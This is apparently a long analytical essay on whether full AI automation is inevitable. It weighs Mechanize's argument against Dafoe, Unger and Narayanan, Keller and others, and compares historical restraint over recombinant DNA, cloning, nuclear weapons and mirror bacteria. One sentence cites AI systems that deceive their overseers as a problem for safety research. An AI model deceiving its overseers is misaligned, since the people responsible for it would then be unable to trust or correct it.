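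Mechanize narrows the claim to deal with counterexamples. Many governments have restricted nuclear power, but there are other ways to make electricity. Nobody is cloning human beings, but a country that did so would wait decades for any advantage. Mechanize contrasts these cases with nuclear weapons and some older failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the controls collapsed within five years.

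The narrower claim is more plausible, but it is much less reassuring to someone who wants to stop worrying about automation. If governments can delay AI and regulate its use, they can influence when it arrives and what form it takes. We also cannot infer from either claim who will be harmed. Delay matters in the stream metaphor too, since a dam that only postpones a flood still gives the people in the valley time to leave.

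Drago objects that nothing could refute the claim, because its defenders can always say that a technology people failed to stop had overwhelming advantages and that one they stopped had small ones. He would be right if Barnett and colleagues judged advantages only by what happened afterwards, but they can partly avoid this. For example, they can work out that any benefit from human cloning would be slow to arrive, since a cloned child would take years to grow up, without knowing whether anyone has been cloned. But they don't say in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be, or how many years of restraint would prove them wrong, and without this the claim isn't properly testable.

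In citing the history of failed bans, Mechanize also assumes that governments will be no better at cooperating in future than in the past. But states can get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them, and AI might help. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads people's conflicting opinions on a policy and drafts a statement they can all support. He said its drafts were better than those of the human mediators the researchers had hired. He also imagines two parties sending AI negotiators into a sealed exchange that reveals only the final deal, or the fact that there is none, so that neither side gives away secrets by bargaining.

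Mechanize's founders could answer that drafting a statement is much easier than persuading rival powers to stop racing, and that better institutions may take generations to build. Nobody can count on coordination improving in time, but the founders have conceded that delay may be possible, and delay would give coordination more time to improve.

### How competition spreads a technology

Barnett and colleagues say that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind, but they don't explain in much detail how falling behind would force it to adopt AI. Dafoe's 2015 account of technological determinism supplies that explanation.

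Dafoe was responding to a long dispute. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had described technology almost as though it had a will of its own. Later scholars, known as social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and found people with different ideas arguing about what to build. They rejected the idea that technology follows its own logic. Dafoe noticed that people who studied events close up tended to become constructivists, while those who studied whole centuries tended to become determinists. He thinks both can be right about what they observe, just as someone watching ripples on the sea can correctly explain them by the wind but miss the tide, which the moon moves.

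Dafoe argues that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through". Each group can adopt a new technology or ignore it. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, it can take markets, resources or territory from the others, who must then adopt the technology too or lose what they have. Over time, the ways of living that survive are the ones that compete well, whether or not people would have chosen them. This can happen without fighting, because leaders can foresee a defeat and avoid it.

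His main example is Japan. For over two centuries, its Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and contact with foreigners. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the Tokugawa regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Tokugawa had made a real choice about technology, but it lasted only until a stronger power decided to challenge it.

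Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments take up technologies from abroad partly to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed the process. If they are right, competitive pressure acts through leaders' decisions, and it should weaken when states have less to fear from one another.

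The pressure is strongest when the advantage is large and comes quickly, when rivals are close enough to exploit it, and when nobody can make them all hold back. The ribbon manufacturers of 1816 were in this position, and their agreement on pay collapsed as one firm after another broke it. The pressure is weaker on a country that is hard to attack, as Japan was for two centuries because it was an island. It is also weak when several designs work about equally well, because no one loses by choosing differently from their rivals. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not plan its housing for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences politics.

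Countries would probably face strong pressure to adopt AI that could do most jobs. A country that refused it for fifty years while its rivals used it might end up poor and unable to defend itself. The pressure to adopt it this year rather than in five years is weaker, especially if rivals agree to wait too. Countries would face even less pressure over how to distribute the money. A government could tax the owners of the machines to support former workers and still have the machines, though it may lose some investment.

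Dafoe's account also poses a problem for Mechanize, because competition rewards wealth and military strength, which can grow while most people's lives get worse. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread across the world even though the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare declined for a long time after it began. If competition is what makes automation unavoidable, its inevitability is no evidence that people will be better off.

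Keller, who largely accepts technological determinism, wrote a sympathetic critique of Mechanize called *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller worries that a government could treat its citizens worse if it no longer needed their work. Rulers who live off oil need their citizens' work less than other rulers do and tend to treat them worse, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lived off automated industry would be in a similar position. Keller concludes that someone who believes economic production shapes society has particular reason to fear an economy in which citizens produce nothing.

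### Changing the order

If technologies came in a fixed order, differential technological development would be pointless. This strategy means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't depend on the engine, so someone could have invented it before the car. Other examples are preparing a vaccine before a disease spreads and developing a safer substitute for a harmful technology.

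Drago's main example is wind and solar power, which used to cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised them while they could not compete, manufacturers learned to make panels and turbines more cheaply as they produced more of them, and now wind and solar compete with fossil fuels on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already accept that people can restrict an energy source when there are alternatives. But whether a technology has a good alternative depends partly on what people choose to develop. Cheap solar power did not exist until people paid to develop it, and many of them did so because they wanted an alternative to coal.

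Dafoe thinks differential development is important but doubts how often it can work. Someone has to find two technologies that are both nearly feasible, which is hard when businesses would pay so much to know of even one, and then predict which will have better consequences over many years. The market might also have produced the protective technology anyway. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. Companies needed something like it to make their products usable, so Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived about two years later. He concludes that safety researchers should look for problems that the market won't solve in time, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers.

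According to Drago, the few researchers and engineers who can push AI forward are best placed to change the order. He says Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half a billion when the person refused. Mechanize needs them too, and its founders end their essay by advertising for engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago replies that nobody needs to recruit for something inevitable. He compares the founders to Karl Marx, who wrote a pamphlet urging on a revolution he thought history guaranteed, and to John Calvin, who preached to people whose salvation he thought God had already decided.

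Mechanize's founders can call full automation inevitable and still recruit engineers without contradicting themselves. Like the engineer who automates claims work, they can hold that only the date is open, and they want help bringing it forward. But if engineers bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, it will come later if they stay away, and they may hasten something else by working elsewhere. An engineer reading the advertisement therefore has an option that the essay omits, since it offers only hastening automation or waiting for others to do it.

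### Automation or collaboration

Such an engineer could instead build AI designed to work with people. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers for now, because it can't yet do more, but they expect systems that need no worker to outcompete such tools in the long run. In their example, a worker with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can clean only the room she is in, whereas a company could build a thousand robots that work alone and clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anybody.

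The argument works well for cleaning because anyone can see whether a room is clean, and few people care how it got that way. It works less well when customers don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft, or when they need to know the reasons for a decision. An insurer might fully automate simple claims and still want a person to handle a disputed one, since the policyholder may want an explanation from someone who can change the decision.

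Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, argue that total automation is only one of the directions AI can take. They do not oppose all automation, and they accept that some of its opponents are protecting their own narrow interests. But they think too much research goes into replacing people and too little into helping them, which they blame partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science.

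Unger and Narayanan set out several technical problems that a field aiming at collaboration would have to solve. Today's agents are mostly "black boxes", which produce a result without usefully showing people how they reached it. A "white-box" agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and doubts as it worked, so that a person could step in before it finished. To build one for law or medicine, developers would need records of how lawyers and doctors do their work, not just the finished documents. Programming already has such records, because programmers publish their code along with the history of its changes. Unger and Narayanan ask us to imagine that programmers had never done this, and that AI produced finished programs in a form that only machines could read. They think programmers would then have seen AI as a threat to their jobs rather than a help.

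The second problem is speed. Current agents give either quick, superficial answers or slow, thorough ones, and the long waits break people's concentration and keep the exchange from really being a conversation. Unger and Narayanan also want people to be able to guide an agent continually as it works. People now usually give it a task, leave, and check the result later.

These proposals show that engineers could try to build something other than a replacement for workers, but not that it would win in the market, and some evidence supports Mechanize. Many programmers have gone from writing code themselves to supervising agents that write it, as Barnett and colleagues would have predicted. Unger and Narayanan report that many of these programmers complain of overload and burnout, but an employer may put up with that if the agents are cheap enough. Unger and Narayanan also observe that companies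 are already collecting records of how people work, often to automate that work. The same records could train a white-box assistant or a replacement. But they also say that a small but growing number of businesses have turned towards collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation.

Drago thinks that the market could favour collaboration for longer than Mechanize expects. He argues that people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them employable. These people far outnumber the companies buying automation, so the makers of these tools will get more feedback and improve them faster. The weakness of this argument is that people can buy such tools only while they have wages. Drago knows this, and concludes that developers must start before automation has gone far. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual people, so he has an interest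 in this conclusion, but he admits that he cannot guarantee success.

Barnett and colleagues are probably right that, for a great deal of work, a machine that needs no human help will eventually be cheaper. The timing still matters, because if collaboration stays competitive for another ten years, a claims clerk who is now fifty-five can reach her pension.

### Why sooner?

As with the claims system, even if full automation is certain, that alone is no reason to hasten it. Barnett and colleagues also need the premise that automating sooner is better for the people affected.

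They do offer a case for this. They expect automation to create vast wealth and to produce medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people. It might also let people end chronic pain, improve their minds and feel more joy. These would be enormous benefits. But if automation is inevitable, people will get most of them without any help from Mechanize. Hastening can take credit only for the extra years in which people enjoy them. (Those years matter most to people who would otherwise die before a cure arrived.)

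We have to weigh this gain against any harm that comes from arriving less prepared. Suppose people gain one unit of benefit from each year of full automation. Bringing it forward by two years gains them two units. But if the hurry leaves governments with worse laws, and people get 5% less benefit in each of the next forty years as a result, they lose 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, which cancels the gain. More generally, hastening by *d* years is worthwhile only if *d* is greater than *l* × *n*, where *l* is the fraction of the yearly benefit lost through poor preparation and *n* is the number of years the loss lasts. The true figures might favour speed, since nobody knows how large the loss would be, or whether governments would use two more years well. Barnett and colleagues say that the benefits of automating all jobs will probably far outweigh the drawbacks, but they are comparing automation with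 no automation, which by their own argument is not an option.

Keller takes both sides of this calculation seriously. Delay can kill people, for example if unions hold up self-driving cars that would have prevented fatal crashes. But how a change happens can matter for generations. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Speeding up automation gives societies less time to prepare for it. Keller accepts that this may be worth the risk, but says the founders should argue for it properly and not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

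The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. In an article earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes at length, Barnett himself put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level, the least a person can live on, at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. He argued that if AI can do everything a worker does, companies can keep adding AI labour but not land and energy. Each extra worker, human or AI, then adds less to output, and wages fall, possibly to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than it costs to keep a person alive. Barnett thought technical progress might hold wages up for a time, but expected that progress to slow eventually.

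Low wages need not mean poverty, and in another post that Drago quotes, Mechanize argues that people will live well on redistributed wealth. Rich countries already tax high incomes more heavily and spend much of their budgets on welfare, though the rich would prefer to keep the money. Mechanize infers that the rich must have less political power than people suppose. This is reasonable, but the governments that redistribute so much today need their citizens' work as well as their votes. Mechanize cites Qatar as a state that shares its wealth without depending on its people's labour. Drago replies that most oil states have done much worse, and that the exceptions tend to be places where citizens could credibly threaten those in power. Barnett has written that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI might then turn out to be bad for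 human welfare.

The October essay includes none of this. It mentions costs only to say that the benefits will probably be greater, which at most shows that automation would pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. It doesn't say who would bear the costs or who would compensate them.

Mechanize does not discuss consent either, apart from writing that the technologies will come "whether we like it or not". Inventors don't normally ask permission, as Mechanize could point out. The makers of word processors didn't ask typists, and if every worker could veto a machine, there would be very few machines. But typists could look for other work, and Mechanize wants to automate that work too. People who would permanently lose their wages might still accept this if they could count on a share of the wealth. Mechanize can't promise them that share, because only governments can tax the owners of the machines, and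 the faster Mechanize succeeds, the less time governments will have to arrange it.

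## Technologies that were held back or slowed

Mechanize's founders treat human cloning and nuclear power as easy to hold back, because neither offered a quick and overwhelming advantage. But people who hold a technology back may want to stop it for good, delay it while they study the dangers, or keep a weapon from reaching more countries. Some of these kinds of restraint might be possible for AI even if others are not.

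### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. As Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), she described the plan at a summer course, and her teacher, Robert Pollack, insisted that the work stop. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first but eventually postponed the work too, because he couldn't be certain it was safe.

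Other biologists carried on. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer gave *E. coli* a gene for resisting an antibiotic, and then, with another of Berg's students, used the bacteria to copy frog genes. Such bacteria might one day make human insulin, or something very dangerous. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend some of this work. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody complied. The moratorium was narrower than its reputation suggests. Yi points out that it covered only two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

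The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules. They adopted two principles, described in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, which gave the public some protection even when a scientist was careless.

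As biologists gained experience, many decided that they had exaggerated the danger. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH loosened the rules in 1978 and twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. So the strict rules governed most of the field for about five years. The episode was not needless, because scientists learned how small the danger was by working under those rules.

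Several things made this restraint possible. Few people could do the experiments, and most of them knew one another. The NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. Waiting also did patients little harm, since diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

Competition soon put the rules under strain. In 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the breach but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, whom Yi quotes, said of the young scientists there that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's own company, Genentech, lawfully avoided the need for the most secure kind of laboratory by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying one from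 human cells, and in 1978 its scientists got bacteria to produce insulin. The rules had pushed Genentech towards a safer method, since they existed because natural DNA might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, which an artificial gene did not.

The public had much less say than the scientists. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer but did not. He wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would control it. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. Johnson reports that some states and towns made their own rules, which gave at least a few people living near the laboratories a voice.

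### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Many governments, including Britain's in 2001, soon banned the cloning of human beings. The United States never passed a federal ban, though some states did. Nearly thirty years after the announcement, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

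Bans are only part of the reason human cloning has not happened. Most attempts to clone animals fail, many of the newborns are sick, and scientists did not produce monkeys by the method used to create Dolly the sheep until 2017. Demand is also weak, because infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Cloning shows that a ban can last for decades when few people want to break it.

Far more people want heritable genome editing, changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 a group of scientists including Baltimore called for a halt to its use in starting pregnancies, though not in research. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that they modelled this on Asilomar and that the model does not transfer. Biologists could test the dangers of engineered bacteria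 inside a laboratory. Tests on cells and animals can reveal some of the faults in an edit, but researchers can learn its lifelong effects on humans only by following people born with it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

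Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since, so the punishment and other scientists' disgust may well have deterred people, though too late for the three children. A ban that one determined person can break may still be worth having if each breach harms only a few people, but it would be much less useful against a technology that could do enormous damage the first time somebody built it.

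The prohibition is now under commercial pressure. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from even considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and many other countries forbid such pregnancies. Yet according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the Californian company Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, another company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026), Tie says she hopes to produce enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift its ban.

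The ban can harm couples such as the Ezras, who are working with Tie. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that often leads to bowel cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was thirteen. Couples in their position can usually test their embryos and implant one without the mutation, which is the main alternative to editing. After several rounds of IVF, the Ezras had one healthy embryo, and Nicole miscarried. They have given Origin three affected embryos for research and also invested in the company.

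Consent cannot settle the matter, because a child can consent neither to an edit nor to inheriting a disease, so much depends on how safe the edit is. Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics set up wherever the law is loose. Before co-founding Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark. At that price many clinics could offer it, and the ban would depend on far more people obeying it.

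### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are much harder to explain away, because they did offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. As Mechanize would expect, nobody stopped the great powers from building them. The United States had the bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Many people expected nuclear weapons to keep spreading. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Kennedy was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, so he may have chosen a high figure. Still, dozens of countries now have the wealth and the engineers to build a bomb, and most of them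 have not tried.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is the best-known reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Five states kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to build any and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because a country that didn't want the bomb had little reason not to sign. Its main contribution was probably reassurance, since a government is less tempted to build a bomb if inspectors can confirm that its neighbours aren't building one. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors while it was a member, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

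American protection probably mattered more to the countries best able to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan could rely on the American arsenal instead of building their own. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance, and South Korea gave it up.

Export controls made nuclear weapons harder to build. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The countries that sold nuclear equipment then began to agree on what they would refuse to sell. These controls had serious gaps. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country still needed large plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium,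 and other governments had a fair chance of noticing them.

People failed to prevent nuclear weapons but have limited their spread for about sixty years. The success is unequal, because most of the world's people live in countries that have renounced these weapons, and they would still suffer in a nuclear war they had no part in starting.

Governments can secretly break a promise to give up a weapon when others can't check on them, as happened with biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty banning these weapons came into force a month after Asilomar. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, kept running a huge secret weapons programme until the early 1990s. Violations are hard to spot because a laboratory that breeds anthrax for a weapon can look much like one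 that studies vaccines.

### Cases where restraint may have been a mistake

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is an attempt by the research group AI Impacts to collect cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical objections. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to find out whether such restraint ever happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the cases in which people went ahead.

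*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, includes three cases that the group investigated. One is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which AI Impacts values at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It attributes the restraint to scientists and environmental groups who opposed even preliminary experiments. Another is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts roughly estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died during the COVID-19 pandemic because such trials were not used. It attributes this partly to the incentives of ethics committees, which people blame for a death in a trial but seldom for deaths while a vaccine is delayed.

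Nuclear power is the third example. Local protests grew into national movements, accidents strengthened them, and governments cancelled plants or, in Germany's case, closed them all. AI Impacts estimates the loss from holding back nuclear power at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year. Countries were able to hold back because they had coal and gas, but coal smoke kills people too. Opponents reduced the number of plants their countries built, which shifted some of the danger from people living near reactors to people breathing dirty air.

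The researchers also list cases they have not investigated, including genetically modified crops, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some may not belong on the list. People gave up airships, for example, at least partly because aeroplanes were better.

### Mirror bacteria

A more recent effort, to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, began before anyone could build them. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

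In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect them, so they might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and crops. The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project.

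Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits on mirror-life research, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The scientists still disagree about how far restrictions should go, because mirror molecules that cannot reproduce might make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

Conditions for restraint on mirror bacteria are unusually good. Few laboratories have the skills, no company has a product to protect, and chemists can make small mirror molecules without making a living cell. An army would have little use for a germ that could kill its own soldiers and ruin its own country's harvests. But two years without a mirror bacterium are very little evidence that restraint works, because nobody could have made one anyway. Restraint will be tested only when a laboratory is close to succeeding.

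### How much this tells us about AI

One objection is that governments and scientists gave up very little in most of these cases, while AI offers wealth and military power soon. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it will be harder to win politicians' support for strict rules on AI than it was for nuclear reactors, because a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover the cost a few years later.

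The objection is right about cloning and mirror bacteria, and largely right about recombinant DNA, where restraint began to weaken once insulin was within reach. Nuclear weapons are only a partial answer to it. Countries can turn down a decisive weapon, but most of those that did had a protector or faced pressure from states that already had the bomb. With AI, the leading companies and governments would have to restrain themselves, which the great powers did not do with nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

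In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles, and the agreement lasted thirty years. Each feared that defences would only lead the other to build more missiles. Each could also watch the other's large radars from space, so neither had to trust the other to comply.

A country's leaders would have less reason to race if they thought nobody could control the most powerful AI. Such an AI would be more like a mirror bacterium than a bomb, because it would endanger whoever built it. But AI systems are useful and profitable long before they are too powerful to control, and people disagree about how powerful that is.

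Advanced AI has some of the conditions that helped slow earlier technologies. A handful of companies train the most capable models. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Training takes place in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, so they are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. Partial substitutes also exist. Keep The Future Human, which argues against building AI that matches people at nearly everything, points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and need much less computing power. A hospital could use a narrow system to read scans, for example, without anyone building one that can do every hospital job.

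Other conditions are missing. AI researchers have no shared rule against building more powerful systems, as biologists have against implanting edited embryos, and no single funder can enforce one as the NIH did. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same as one serving films or forecasting the weather, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the company's records. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The chip bottleneck may not last either, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, however well it is designed. A limit on chips would have to become stricter every few years to keep preventing the training of equally capable models.

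## Giving up on steering: legislators, citizens and "death with dignity"

Only legislators could impose a limit on chips and keep tightening it, so it matters a great deal whether they think anyone can steer AI. If they give up, there may be no law at all. Citizens and researchers can give up too, but a citizen who does so withdraws only one vote and perhaps a signature.

### The Senate hearings

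In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme to find assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. They repeatedly assumed that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

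Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter, published four months earlier, that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach infers that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not pass laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

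The inference is only half right, because Blumenthal had given up on steering when AI would arrive but was still trying to steer its form. He treated a pause as something to predict, although he chaired a body that could have proposed one. But his gold rush comparison was a complaint about missing laws, and about six weeks later he and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan to make companies get a licence before developing the most powerful models. Congress has not enacted the plan.

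Blumenthal correctly forecast that no pause would come. But unlike a weather forecaster, a senator who predicts that Congress will not act is partly predicting his own conduct and that of colleagues who listen to him.

Leach also notices that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that strict rules would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI will be developed somewhere and a strict American law would drive the work abroad. That is a reason for Congress to seek agreements with other countries. It is a weaker reason to leave American companies alone, because they are ahead of most rivals, and slowing them could gain some time even if others carried on.

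### How a belief in inevitability can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Mechanize quotes on simultaneous invention, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his 1948 example, customers falsely believe that a sound bank is about to fail, and they cause it to fail by all withdrawing their money.

Something similar could happen with AI. If legislators think restraint is hopeless, they do not write the laws that would make it possible. Companies and governments that expect a race prepare to win it, and their rivals notice the preparations. Investors who think the technology is certain to arrive fund the chips and researchers it needs. Russell told the senators that AI matching human abilities might be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called this a "magnet" pulling people forward.

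*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the expectation of an AI race to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 he argued that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, would give its owners such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build it first. Fisher and Severini focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work. If AGI does become inevitable, they think it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

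Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A company that thinks its rival will race with probability *q* can expect 4(1 − *q*) from holding back and 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* from racing, so holding back is better only when *q* is less than one-third. Neither company races if both put *q* below that threshold. If both put it higher, they both race, and each correctly predicts the other's choice, even though both would have preferred to hold back together.

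If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, however, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Reassurance then achieves nothing, and the companies need an enforceable agreement. Fisher and Severini's argument therefore applies best to companies that fear a race more than they want to win it. They offer it as a conceptual point and do not test it against what companies have done.

They do show how much a confident forecast of AGI has to assume, including that past trends in technology will continue. Sceptics make such assumptions too. In the early 2000s the forecaster Theodore Modis, who criticised predictions of endless exponential growth, fitted a curve that levels off to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72% of people. But Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92%.

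The leaders of AI companies help form these expectations. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words and confident throughout, while Amodei's is ten times longer and full of qualifications. Barkett finds that both men nevertheless distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, present AI as the next step in human history, mention risks without changing their forecasts, and make companies like theirs seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests. Drawing on earlier sociologists, Barkett adds that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

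Some of Barkett's reading is persuasive. Altman summarises decades of research in the phrase "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund it and could have funded something else. But Barkett sometimes reads more inevitability into the essays than they contain. Altman lists "human will" among the things needed to reach his Intelligence Age. Amodei claims that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

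Readers can check the quotations in studies like these to see what people said and which options they left out, but the quotations don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Leach suggests that senators took up the industry's assumptions, and quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia saying that the genie was out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Barkett acknowledges having only two texts and no evidence of how readers responded. Researchers could test whether talk of inevitability causes resignation by exposing some people to it and not others, chosen at random, and then asking both groups whether they would support a law.

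### Citizens who cannot opt out

Citizens cannot pass a law by themselves, and many feel they cannot even avoid AI. In June 2026 Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for a report on resistance to AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most often over privacy and security concerns. But 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. The share who saw more risks than benefits was 52%, up from 48% in October 2023, a small change for surveys of this kind.

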